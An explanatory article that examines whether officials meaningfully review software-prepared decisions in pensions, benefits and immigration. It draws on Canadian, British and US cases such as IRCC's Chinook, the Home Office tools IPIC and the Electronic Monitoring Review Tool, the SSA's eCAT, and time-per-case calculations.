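# Rubber-stamping of machine-prepared decisions by human officials in pensions, benefits and immigration

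## Machine-prepared decisions and the official who signs them

Governments decide millions of pension, benefit and immigration cases a year, and software now does much of the work before an official approves the result. A machine-prepared decision is a decision about a person that software has sorted, scored, recommended or drafted before an official signs it. The sign-off is the official's approval, given by signature or by a click in a case system, that gives the decision legal effect. Critics say that many sign-offs amount to rubber-stamping, meaning that the official approves without an examination that could have changed the outcome. Agencies usually reply that a trained person makes every final decision. Both can be true of the same case, since an official can formally decide it without having examined it.

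### One refusal in Canada

Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, applied for permanent residence in Canada while she was a post-doctoral researcher at McMaster University. About a year later, in February 2026, the federal immigration department (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, or IRCC) refused her because, it said, her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The immigration lawyer Deidre Powell recounts in *When AI gets it wrong* (2026) that the duties in the refusal letter included wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Adé had never done such work or claimed to. According to a disclaimer in the letter, the department had used generative AI in reviewing the application, and an officer had verified all the generated content.

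Her lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he would love to see what the officer saw. The department answered that a human officer had made the decision and that generative AI had played no role, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026), whose headline misstates her nationality. Vukelic asked for reconsideration, and the department reopened the file.

The department's answer leaves a gap. The invented duties were the reason for the refusal, so if software wrote them, it supplied the reason, no matter who made the decision. A briefing note for the minister from the same month, IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), leaves the same gap. It rules out generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications", yet lists creating summaries as one of the department's uses of it. An officer who relies on a wrong summary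 can reach a wrong decision even if no tool recommended it.

Still, the public facts do not show how the error got through. The officer may have approved a generated description without opening Adé's documents, or read them and then let the wrong text into the letter. Comparing the letter with the application would have exposed the mistake either way. A single case also cannot show how often this happens.

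### What software does before sign-off

Software can do four different things to a case before an official signs.

**Triage** is sorting cases into queues that get different amounts of scrutiny. IRCC has used statistical models to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India since 2018, and from all other countries since January 2022. The models automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications and leave the rest to officers. The department says none of its tools can refuse an application or recommend refusal. It also trains officers not to treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse, which is sensible because an officer could easily take the queue as a hint to do so.

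**Scoring** assigns a number or rank to a case, such as the likelihood that a payment is wrong. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps officials prioritise claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Staff then decide what happens to the claim. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab in which only 21% of reviews found a payment error. If that rate held for the claims the model picks, an official who assumed that every selected claim contained an error would be wrong about four times in five.

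**Recommending** means proposing an answer that the official can accept or change. When someone claims Employment and Support Allowance, a British benefit for people whose health limits their work, a tool at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compares the condition they typed in with a central list and proposes the closest match. An agent then reviews the case and decides on the award. According to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*, the department puts the tool's accuracy at 87% and says it has trained staff to check the match and not "simply accept" it. This tool recommends one entry in the file, but other systems could recommend the outcome of the case.

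**Drafting the reasons** is the preparatory step closest to the official's signature. Officers at Canada's immigration department (IRCC) have used a tool called Chinook since 2018. It takes applicants' data from the official case system and condenses pages of documents into a few lines, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*. It also helps officers prepare reasons, as Karas and Asadi note in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026). IRCC stresses that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, but this matters less than it seems to because an officer can sign a decision based on a few lines whether a language model or a spreadsheet produced them.

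The immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) lists triage systems, risk indicators, case summaries and refusal templates among the tools that shape what a Canadian officer sees. One officer may face all four on a single file, and the combination is harder to check than any one tool. A risk indicator gives the officer a reason to expect a refusal, the summary may leave out the document that would have resolved the concern, and the template supplies wording for the refusal letter.

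### Why a person signs

Legislation normally gives the power to decide to a named office-holder, such as a minister or an immigration officer, who must consider the individual case, let the person put their side, and give reasons. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear." It allowed subordinates to take and sift the evidence, provided the decider considered what they prepared. The law has therefore long accepted that someone else may prepare a decision.

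Much of the practical check on officials who sign machine-prepared decisions comes from the duty to give reasons. US law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to tell claimants what evidence the Secretary considered, which findings went in their favour and, after a denial, which requirements they failed to meet. Canadian courts require reasons that respond to the evidence. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) identifies the need for a rationale as one motive for including a human in automated processes. It makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters such as a sport fishing licence, where a reasonably prompt appeal to a person is enough.

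Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that some exercises of public authority need a human who can be made to answer for them, however good the machine's output. This argument supports involving a person only if that person really is in a position to answer for the decision. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto ask whether a human's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic, and find EU law unclear on the point.

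Not every statute requires a human to make the decision. Canada's immigration act allows automated systems to make decisions, so IRCC's rule that only officers refuse applications goes further than that provision requires. Legal systems differ on what counts as enough human involvement.

### Telling rubber-stamping apart from its neighbours

Whether an official rubber-stamped a decision depends on what would have happened if the machine's output had been wrong. Agreeing with a correct output is justified if the official would have noticed an error visible in the file and could have changed the decision. Otherwise, the official rubber-stamped the decision, even though it was correct. The signature looks the same either way, so nobody can identify rubber-stamping from agreement alone.

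When a decision is fully automated, no official signs it. The VA's pension service grants some survivors' claims for death benefits without human involvement and passes the claims it cannot grant to staff. In the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), auditors estimated that at least 8,000 of some 8,100 automated grants over twelve months had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. Many defects were omissions, such as incomplete summaries of the evidence, and in most cases the evidence did support the grant. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The process had no human reviewers who could have caught these errors. For disability claims, by contrast, the VA says that a trained employee decides every claim.

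Careless approval is also older than computers, as the complaint in *Morgan* shows, and officials still make mistakes on a large scale. VA claims processors mishandled an estimated 9,300 of 27,100 cases involving cuts to disability pay, about 34%, according to a watchdog report described in MyMilitaryBenefits' *VA Inspector General*. A fair assessment of machine-prepared decisions has to compare them with that sort of record, not with an ideal in which every official reads every page. Software adds speed and repetition. Unlike a tired clerk's scattered mistakes, the mistake produced by a defective rule recurs in every case the rule affects until someone corrects it.

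### Quasi-automation

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, the political scientist Ben Wagner (2019) defines "quasi-automation" as the inclusion of humans as a basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated system. Later writers have taken up the term. Wagner was concerned partly because legal protections against fully automated decisions often stop applying once a human takes part. An organisation can therefore escape them by adding a person who changes nothing and is left with "responsibility but little agency".

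Wagner discusses three cases: drivers of partly self-driving cars, moderators of social media posts, and police who search air passengers picked out by an algorithm. None comes from pensions or benefits. His claim that a police officer would hardly ever ignore a lead from the system is based partly on conversations with people who know the field. The cases illustrate rubber-stamping well enough, but they do not measure how common it is.

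Wagner's seven criteria are more useful for a benefits office. A process is more likely to be quasi-automated when the human has little time, support or relevant expertise, and when the human must adapt to the system instead of the reverse. The human also needs all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision. The liability criterion is counterintuitive, because the more legal blame the human would bear for a failure, the more likely it is that the organisation put them there to take it. Wagner also expects a real decision-maker to disagree with the machine regularly. This test is weaker than the others, because even a careful reviewer would rarely have reason to disagree with a very accurate machine.

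### The argument against sign-off as a safeguard

The case against relying on sign-off rests on four premises.

1. Machine-prepared decisions arrive in greater numbers than the available officials can properly review.
2. Agencies have financial reasons not to add reviewers.
3. Officials who review in a hurry defer to the machine.
4. An official who defers cannot properly carry responsibility for the decision.

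If all four premises hold in an office, the official's sign-off provides neither individual consideration of the case nor a person answerable for the decision, which were the reasons for having a human there. Each premise could be false, and different evidence would refute each.

Large case totals prove little by themselves about whether officials have time to check each case. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the VA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in the 2025 fiscal year. The VA also had a backlog of 600,000 claims at the time of a congressional hearing covered in FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, but 80% of those were waiting for evidence, not for a signature. Automation can also give officers more time for hard cases if it clears the routine ones, as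 IRCC says its automation does. If an office's records showed that officials had enough time per case for a competent check, that would refute the premise that they are too rushed to check.

The financial incentive is easier to see. The DWP says its medical matching tool has saved 42,500 staff hours over about 780,000 cases, or a little over three minutes a case. An extra three-minute check on each would use up nearly all of that saving. Yet agencies pay for review when errors cost them money, and the DWP credits its Universal Credit reviews with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments. The incentive to pay for review is probably weakest where a mistake deprives a claimant who never appeals. Staff cuts alongside new software do not prove a financial motive for skipping review. At the same hearing, the Democratic congresswoman Nikki Budzinski complained that 2,700 VA claims examiners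 had been cut since January 2025, while IRCC denies any link between its own staff reductions and AI. An agency that spent its savings on reviewers, or hired more of them as its caseload grew, would be evidence against the premise.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time and productivity targets push officials from scrutiny towards routine acceptance. He also reports that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers got worse at spotting even obvious errors. If so, time pressure is only part of the cause, and giving officials more time might not be enough to solve the problem. But there is some evidence that reviewers do not accept everything. The first version of the DWP's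 matching tool, in use until 2024, was right only 35% of the time and left agents to correct the remaining 65%, so they evidently do reject outputs, at least when a tool fails often and visibly. The decisive measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct. If it stayed high in experiments as time grew short, the claim that officials defer to machines under pressure would be wrong.

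Responsibility is partly a moral question, so measurement alone cannot settle it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe "agency laundering", in which people obscure their own moral responsibility by letting a technology take an action, which keeps others from demanding an account. Wagner argues that people with little control should not bear heavy liability, while IRCC maintains that its officers "remain accountable for outcomes". Who is right depends partly on the officer's working conditions. If an officer could have called for the full file, taken longer or declined to sign without penalty, deferring was a choice and blaming the officer is fair. A defender of sign-off can point out that ministers answer for thousands of decisions they never see. This supports holding the top of the agency responsible but gives no reason to hold the officer who signed responsible.

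### An invented pension office

Suppose software in a pension office prepares 12,000 pension recalculations each month and gets 4% of them wrong. Ten officers sign the recalculations, and each has 100 working hours a month to do it, or 60,000 minutes between them. These figures are invented, and a real office would often not know its error rate.

Of the 12,000 recalculations the machine produces in this office each month, 480 are wrong. Officers who examined every case and caught every error would change those 480 and approve the other 11,520, agreeing with the machine 96% of the time. On the cases they approved, their signatures would look the same as those of officers who approved everything without reading it.

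## Finding the point at which the case is decided

A signature alone doesn't show whether an official rubber-stamped a decision, so anyone judging a review has to look at what happened earlier. Most processes have a step after which nobody normally changes the outcome. When that step comes before the sign-off, even a careful, well-trained official is approving something already settled.

To find the step at which a case is decided, a reviewer can list everything that happens to the case between the first data entry and the letter or payment, including the steps that no official touches. The reviewer then asks four questions about each step.

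1. What has the software already fixed? It may have selected the data, left some cases out, or set a score or date that later steps take as given.
2. What does the official see? Someone who sees a recommendation without the evidence behind it has nothing to check it against.
3. Which outcomes does the screen offer? If the law allows an outcome that the screen omits, the official has to know about it and find another way to reach it.
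4. What does each choice cost in effort? The cost includes clicks, text boxes, a supervisor's approval and the time allowed for a change of mind.

User guides, training material and screenshots usually answer these questions better than an agency's public statements, which tend to be about who makes the final decision.

An official's ability to correct a mistake can depend on practical details such as how errors are reported. In October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, moved its border watchlist to a new system called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Under Helios, staff had to report errors to whoever owned the source data, but had no dedicated way of doing so. They were also told to leave personal information out of these reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting, according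 to *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them. An officer could therefore recognise a mistake and still be unable to stop it from triggering the traveller's next check. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, and by March 2026 staff had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents.

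### IPIC: choosing the next case and the next action

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is a Home Office tool for immigration enforcement. The department described how it works to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) reproduces the description. A "business rule" includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions and recommends which immigration action to consider next. The rule starts from the widest possible pool of records. Managers can narrow the results to suit their priorities, and the tool lists what remains in order of priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation. An accepted action goes ahead only after someone enters it in the main casework system.

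By the time the caseworker looks at the screen, the software has fixed which cases come up, in what order and with what recommended action, using records that may be wrong. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the internal documents after a year of requests and described them in October 2024. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that IPIC draws on data about people's detention, health, vulnerabilities and GPS location, and that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Outsiders cannot fully establish what the caseworker sees beside each recommendation, because the Home Office redacted the user guides before releasing them.

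The screen makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, because officials have to explain only their rejections. They also have more time to change a rejection than an acceptance, so they have less time to correct a mistake when they wrongly accept the tool's recommendation. Privacy International asks what would stop staff with heavy caseloads from rubber-stamping recommendations when that is so much less work.

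There is an innocent reason to require explanations only when officers reject a recommendation. Suppose a written explanation takes ten minutes in the invented pension office. A perfect reviewer would reject 480 recommendations a month, and explaining those rejections would take 4,800 minutes, or 8% of the officers' time. Explaining the 11,520 approvals as well would take another 115,200 minutes, nearly twice the 60,000 they have. Explanations of rejections also help whoever maintains the rules, because they point to recommendations that went wrong.

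The rule still favours approval in the individual case. An officer with a doubt can approve with a click, or spend ten minutes writing an explanation that a manager may question. A wrong approval leaves no explanation to question. The doubt therefore has to be strong enough to justify ten minutes' work, and some of the 480 errors will raise only a weak one. The released documents describe the screen but not what staff do with it, so the number of errors that would be approved for this reason is unknown, both in the invented office and at the Home Office.

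The Home Office replied that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject those they think inappropriate, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also stressed that accepting a recommendation does not by itself make anything happen. The absence of targets removes one obvious source of pressure, but rejecting a recommendation still takes more effort than accepting it. The Home Office did not mention targets for the number of cases a caseworker completes, which would make it harder to spend ten minutes explaining a rejection. Entering the action in the casework system is a second safeguard only if the person doing it looks at the case again, rather than copying across what they have just accepted.

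The department also argued that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should deal with first, not whether to grant or refuse anything. But it also said that the accept button means "the immigration action is appropriate", so a caseworker who clicks it is giving an opinion about the action as well as the order of the queue. According to Privacy International, training materials refer to recommendations about returns, the conditions of immigration bail and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay. The Home Office denies using IPIC's rules for decisions on removal directions or bail conditions.

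Both accounts could be accurate. The tool might suggest that someone review a person's bail conditions without suggesting what those conditions should be. But the Home Office also told the regulator that the requester's list of decisions did not cover all immigration casework, and that the department had been right to answer only the question asked. The public therefore knows of several decisions that IPIC does not make, but knows much less about which actions it recommends.

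A tool that only sets the order of cases can still affect their outcome. The Home Office argued that the criteria should stay secret because people who knew them could make their cases extremely low priority, "thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action". If a low position in the queue can amount to escaping enforcement, the queue helps determine who faces it. A caseworker may still decide the cases near the top, but may never reach those near the bottom, which suits people who fear removal and harms people who need their case resolved.

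### The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool: setting the period and the wording

People on immigration bail, who are out of detention while the Home Office deals with their cases, may have to wear a GPS ankle tag. In *Mark Nelson, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2024), the Upper Tribunal held that the department's policy makes regular reviews an integral part of lawful monitoring. A later finding that the tag was justified does not make up for a missed or unlawful review, although it can affect the person's remedy.

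The Home Office uses software for these reviews too. On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about both IPIC and the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). The legal submission is 94 pages long, according to Computer Weekly. Its evidence is mostly documents that the group and other organisations obtained under freedom of information law.

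The documents contain more on the four questions for this tool than for IPIC. A harm score sets a minimum period on the tag, so a caseworker who opens the review before that period ends already has an answer. The tool cannot recommend ending monitoring. It also supplies ready-made text for the decision, including the words "I have decided".

Standard paragraphs are far older than this software, and they are fine for setting out the law or explaining how to appeal. "I have decided" is different because it reports what a particular person did. Somebody wrote that sentence before the caseworker opened the file, and it reads the same whether the caseworker weighed the evidence or accepted the tool's answer within seconds, so a tribunal that later reads the decision cannot tell from it which happened. A caseworker who wants to end monitoring gets no ready-made wording from the recommendation and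 probably has to write the reasons alone.

The Home Office carried out 1,768 reviews in about three months of 2023, and 0.9% of them, covering about 16 people, ended monitoring. The tool cannot recommend ending monitoring, so if caseworkers used it in all of these reviews, the 16 cases show that they could still reach that result. The figure does not show how many of the other 1,752 or so reviews should also have ended monitoring. The rate may be low for more than one reason, including that very few people met the conditions. Two further numbers would help: the share of reviews that ended monitoring before the Home Office introduced the tool, and the share of the 1,768 in which the minimum period had already run out.

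A similar tool in the United States allows a before-and-after comparison. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk assessment to help officers decide whom to detain, and at one point it removed "release" from the recommendations the software could make. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) reports one study's estimate that the change cut releases by half. Officers could evidently still release people without a recommendation to do so, since releases did not fall to zero, although Eli Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, treats the change as eliminating an outcome. The agency may also have told officers it wanted fewer releases, in which case the software was not the only cause. Even so, the estimate suggests that officials choose an outcome much less often once the tool stops recommending it, which is a reason to take the gap in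 the British tool seriously.

For a person whose minimum period is still running, the outcome is probably fixed when the tool applies the harm score, before the caseworker considers anything. That would change if caseworkers could correct the score and had the evidence to do so. Anyone auditing the tool should therefore find out who enters the information behind the score, whether the caseworker can see it, and what happens to the minimum period when some of that information turns out to be wrong.

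### What the regulator has and has not decided

The ICO's notice of November 2024 is the closest thing to an official verdict on IPIC, and it favours the Home Office. The Commissioner accepted that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and only recommends which cases to prioritise. The person who requested the documents argued that the training guide pointed to a wider use, but the Commissioner read the withheld material in full and disagreed. That conclusion deserves some weight, because nobody outside the government had seen as much of the material.

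The Commissioner, however, was considering a narrow question. The Home Office had withheld parts of some requested documents, and the Commissioner had to decide whether releasing those parts would be likely to harm immigration control. The requester also raised data protection law, but the Commissioner treated most of that argument as separate from the exemption. Nothing in the notice suggests that the ICO watched caseworkers at work or examined what share of recommendations they accept. The notice also came nine months before Privacy International's complaint and does not deal with the tagging tool.

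Privacy International says that the use of the tools "appears to often involve limited human involvement", and that the Home Office "may in certain cases" be making solely automated decisions, which in data protection law means decisions without meaningful human involvement. This is a much weaker claim than saying that officials rubber-stamp everything. The group attributes the problem to unclear and inconsistent guidance and to what it calls "design nudges" towards acceptance, but evidence of a nudge does not show how much it affects officials' decisions. The complaint also alleges that the Home Office may never have assessed the data protection risks of the tagging tool. If so, the department missed one of the occasions on which it should have had to ask what its caseworkers contribute.

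No outcome of the complaint had been reported by the end of May 2026. The ICO reprimanded the Home Office in November 2026 over Helios, the border watchlist system, but that reprimand concerned neither of these tools. Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice on GPS Tagging* reports that the tagging of people who arrive by small boat and other irregular routes has ended, but that new policy documents still fall short of what the regulator asked for. The group sees an Act adopted in December 2025 as an attempt to make electronic monitoring routine.

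IPIC appears to still be in use. The campaigning organisation Open Rights Group named it in an October 2026 report on Home Office technology, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which summarises a story in The Guardian. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims. This response leaves unclear how much of an enforcement case is already fixed when a caseworker accepts a recommendation.

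### eCAT: fixing the order of the reasons

Software can also shape an official's reasoning while leaving every outcome open. Examiners who make the initial decision on US disability claims must use the Social Security Administration's (SSA) Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). Regulations set out five questions for them to answer in order: whether the claimant is working, whether the condition is severe, whether it matches a listed impairment, whether the claimant can do their old job, and whether they can do any other. eCAT takes the examiner through these questions on a series of screens with required fields. It then generates a standard explanation of the decision, which administrative law judges and federal courts read if the claimant appeals.

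The law fixes the five questions, but the software determines the order in which examiners consider the evidence, their options at each stage and the form of their explanations. Talbert is concerned that legally permitted reasoning will be missing from the explanation if eCAT makes it impossible or awkward to enter. A judge reading the file cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected the point or had nowhere to enter it, and the claimant cannot see the omission to challenge it.

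His main example is a change in version 9.0 of eCAT. The SSA uses a set of tables to reach a finding from a claimant's remaining capacity, age, education and work experience, and one entry in those tables is Rule 204.00. The SSA told staff in a message that eCAT would now stop examiners from "inadvertently" using that rule to direct a decision, although the regulation itself had not changed.

The example shows that a software setting can change how a regulation works in every case at once. It is weaker evidence that the change harmed anyone. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the SSA was trying to stop examiners from misapplying the rule, and doing so may well have spared some claimants a wrong refusal. Talbert gives no figures for how outcomes changed, and he acknowledges that the removal of ICE's release option is the stronger example.

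Required fields can also make a review more genuine. An examiner who must record an answer to each of the five questions finds it harder to skip one than an examiner with a blank page, and a judge can see which answer was wrong. The tagging tool's ready-made text lacks this advantage if it is already filled in when the examiner receives it. When auditing such software, it helps to separate the fields the examiner must fill in from those the software has already filled, and to check whether the examiner can enter a reason that fits none of them.

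### The Universal Credit trial: choosing whom to review

The model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing on Universal Credit claims is used earlier still. It helps to select claims for review and is not used after that. The department's permanent secretary, Dame Sarah Healey, says that human judgment remains at the centre of the process, and nothing made public so far contradicts her. The model does not draft a refusal, and the official who opens the claim can find that the payments are correct or wrong, or that the file needs more evidence.

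Most existing reviews find no payment error, but the people selected still go through an intrusive check. A careful official can close such a review quickly but cannot undo the worry and paperwork. For these claimants the important decision was the selection, which may be unfair. According to the Administrative Fairness Lab, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Even if an official decides every selected claim correctly, any unfair pattern in who gets selected remains.

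IBTimes UK reports that the DWP will keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. People committing fraud could indeed use the criteria to avoid review. But confidentiality also means that claimants may not learn why the department chose them, and so cannot challenge a mistaken reason. Healey says the trial will follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

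Much depends on whether the official also sees the model's risk score, which could influence how they read an ambiguous bank statement. Public descriptions of the trial do not make this clear.

A second source of selection began in October 2026, when the department issued its first notice requiring banks to check accounts that receive benefits. Banks will flag claimants who may have undeclared savings or have stayed abroad longer than the rules allow. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing and only identifies cases that may need further enquiries. Officials will need to remember this if a claimant has both a bank flag and a high score from the model, because both warnings may come from the same savings balance and so be weaker evidence than they appear.

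### When selecting or structuring amounts to deciding

Talbert proposes that a system's design may function as a binding rule if it meets three conditions: officials must use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests; it limits the legally permissible reasoning open to them across cases; and its structure becomes part of the official record that courts review. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed binding rule and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert argues that agencies should assess major changes to such systems, but not minor changes to a screen, under the same requirements.

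On his account, eCAT meets all three conditions. The tagging tool might too, if caseworkers have to use it and its text goes into the file, although a British court would apply different law. The Universal Credit model does not meet them, because staff can reason as they like once they have the claim.

Every rulebook narrows what officials can do. A paper manual could set a minimum period on the tag, and a paper form has only so many boxes. Uniform limits also stop two people with identical cases from getting different answers because they had different officials. Talbert's distinction is that the examiner cannot adjust the software to fit the case. Publicity seems to be at least as important a difference. People can read a published manual, argue about it and challenge it in court, whereas outsiders needed a year of requests to learn that IPIC requires reasons on one side only. A minimum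 tagging period in a published policy would constrain caseworkers just as much, but the people wearing the tags would know what to contest.

The three conditions were designed to cover structure, and they miss selection. A broader test is whether a perfectly diligent official, with unlimited time but only the information, options and powers that the process provides, would have let a machine error through at sign-off. If so, the software decided that case. The EU's highest court took a related view in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores that determine later decisions.

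The test gives different results for different people in the same process. Suppose the invented pension office adds a model that picks 3,000 of the 12,000 monthly recalculations for individual review, and officers sign the other 9,000 as a batch. Suppose the model is fairly good, and the 3,000 include 300 of the 480 errors. Perfect officers would correct all 300 but sign the other 180 without opening them, so the office could not catch more than 62.5% of errors however well it trained its staff. For people in the batch, the case was decided when the model did not select them. Canadian visa triage is different because automatic approval favours the applicant, whereas a pensioner in the batch may be losing money.

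A missing recommendation is harder to classify. The diligent official would find a way to end monitoring or order a release, as some real officials did, so the software has not strictly decided those cases. Requiring officials to explain why they reject a recommendation does not prevent them from rejecting it either. A missing option or a required explanation matters because real officials are not perfectly diligent and have limited time. The fewer minutes they have for a case, the more a ten-minute explanation will discourage them from rejecting the recommendation.

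## Working out how much time each case gets

An official who has the evidence, the options and the authority to reject a machine's output still needs time to use them. The average time comes from one division:

minutes per case = staff minutes available ÷ cases to sign

In the invented pension office, ten officers have 60,000 minutes a month for 12,000 recalculations, or five minutes per case. Suppose a competent review takes 25 minutes, because the officer has to open the pensioner's record, check the dates and earnings, and redo the calculation. Reviewing all 12,000 cases would then take 300,000 minutes a month. Each officer has 6,000 minutes a month, so the office would need 50 officers.

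Hard cases take longer than average, which leaves less time for the rest. If the officers spend 25 minutes on each of the 1,000 hardest recalculations, they have 35,000 minutes left for the other 11,000, or a little over three minutes each.

Published staff totals can make the time per case look much longer than it is. The UK's visit visa operation had over 1,400 staff and processed over 1.29 million applications in the first nine months of 2022, according to the immigration news service EIN. That is about five applications per person per working day, or nearly an hour and a half for each. But the staff total probably includes many people who don't decide applications. An auditor needs to know how many people sign decisions, and how many hours they have for casework after training, meetings and paperwork. To find out how long a competent review takes, the auditor can time experienced officers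 who have no target to meet, using a set of files that includes some known errors.

The time available per case is better evidence against real review than for it. If officers have less time than it takes to open and read the documents, most of their sign-offs cannot be real reviews, but officers who have enough time may still have spent it on something else.

### Daily targets in two British visa offices

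Agencies seldom publish how many minutes officials spend on each case, but *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) recorded this in detail. David Bolt, then the UK's chief inspector of borders and immigration, examined two visa offices that used a "streaming tool", which rated each application Green, Amber or Red for risk based on a series of yes/no questions about the applicant. An officer then decided the application. The Home Office suspended the tool in 2020 after legal action by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove, so this evidence is dated, but few later sources are as specific about time.

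Managers set a daily benchmark for each colour. Those in Croydon, south London, expected an officer to decide 75 Green visit applications a day, or 35 Amber, or 25 Red. In a seven-hour day, that allows under 6 minutes for a Green application, 12 for an Amber and about 17 for a Red. Istanbul had similar benchmarks, plus a "Super Green" category with a target of 100 a day, or about four minutes each. For applications to settle in Britain, the benchmark at both offices was 12 decisions a day, or 35 minutes each.

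In late 2016 family visit applications rose, and Istanbul's officers averaged 137 decisions a day each. Bolt calculated that this allowed just over three minutes per decision, which he thought left even an experienced officer little time to consider the evidence. Senior managers replied that they had borrowed decision-makers from elsewhere and that some staff may have worked longer days, so the true time per decision was probably somewhat higher.

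Officers did not always follow the colour ratings. In January and February 2017 Croydon approved 96% of its Green visit applications but also 49% of its Red ones, although a Red rating meant that refusal was more likely. The Green approvals are harder to interpret because, as in the pension office, agreement alone does not show whether officers read the files. Managers were unlikely to find out, because their compulsory checks covered decisions that went against the rating and left out Green approvals, the largest group. Even without these approvals, Croydon's five managers had more than 3,600 decisions to check in those two months.

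Time per case also doesn't explain which office kept better records. From August to October 2016, Istanbul's officers averaged between 72 and 117 visit decisions a day and Croydon's between 34 and 59. Inspectors found that 25 of 40 approval notes from Croydon were incomplete or generic, against none of 40 from Istanbul. The offices handled different mixes of cases and had different levels of support. Istanbul had few staffing problems, and local staff could do the photocopying. Croydon had as few as two of its eight managers in post, and its officers did their own photocopying, which the benchmarks didn't allow for. Good notes don't guarantee good decisions, though. In about a fifth of the sampled cases at each office, inspectors could not confirm from the documents on file that the decision was reasonable.

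### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

In spring 2025 the US government checked foreign students against a national crime database and terminated thousands of their records in SEVIS, the system that schools and agencies use to track them. Andre Watson, a senior Homeland Security official, explained the process to a judge that April (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names through the database in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits. After checking that the records matched the right people, they sent about 6,400 names to the State Department.

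Software searched the 1.3 million names and only the hits needed a person, so dividing the staff's time by all the names would give a misleading figure of a few seconds each. If the employees worked eight-hour days on nothing else, they had between 48,000 and 144,000 minutes, or three to nine minutes per hit, plus whatever time the contractors added. Watson said that his staff reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome, and they had enough time to do at least that.

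Emails about one batch of 735 students show how quickly the approval came. Watson sent the list to the State Department at 4:58 pm on 1 April, and the reply came at 3:35 pm the next day. The State Department asked Homeland Security to terminate the records of students without a valid visa. For those with valid visas, it asked only how to prioritise revoking the visas. Fifteen minutes after the reply, a division chief at Homeland Security ordered that the records of everyone on the list be terminated.

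Fifteen minutes for 735 people is a little over a second each. The cases had already received some attention, since Watson's staff had sorted the hits and the State Department had run the names through its own systems. But the final order went further than the reply it answered, which had not asked Homeland Security to terminate the records of students with valid visas, and nobody could have reconsidered 735 files in fifteen minutes.

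A government lawyer told the judge that a later check had found 23 students matched to the wrong person's crime record. The matching was therefore fairly accurate. The more important problem was that a match didn't necessarily mean a student had committed a crime, because the database includes missing persons and people whom the police arrested but never charged. Akshar Patel, the student who sued, was in it for reckless driving, and his entry showed that the case had been dismissed. Reading that entry takes well under a minute, so a shortage of time doesn't explain why his name stayed on the list.

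Watson said the State Department sent back every name it had received. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* notes that it remains unclear whether case-by-case review at either department spared anyone. Courts made many of the corrections instead. Judges had ruled against the government in dozens of cases by the time it backed down, according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

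### What a longer review would cost

For an office that is short of minutes, the next calculation is how many mistakes the shortage lets through:

errors that pass = cases × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

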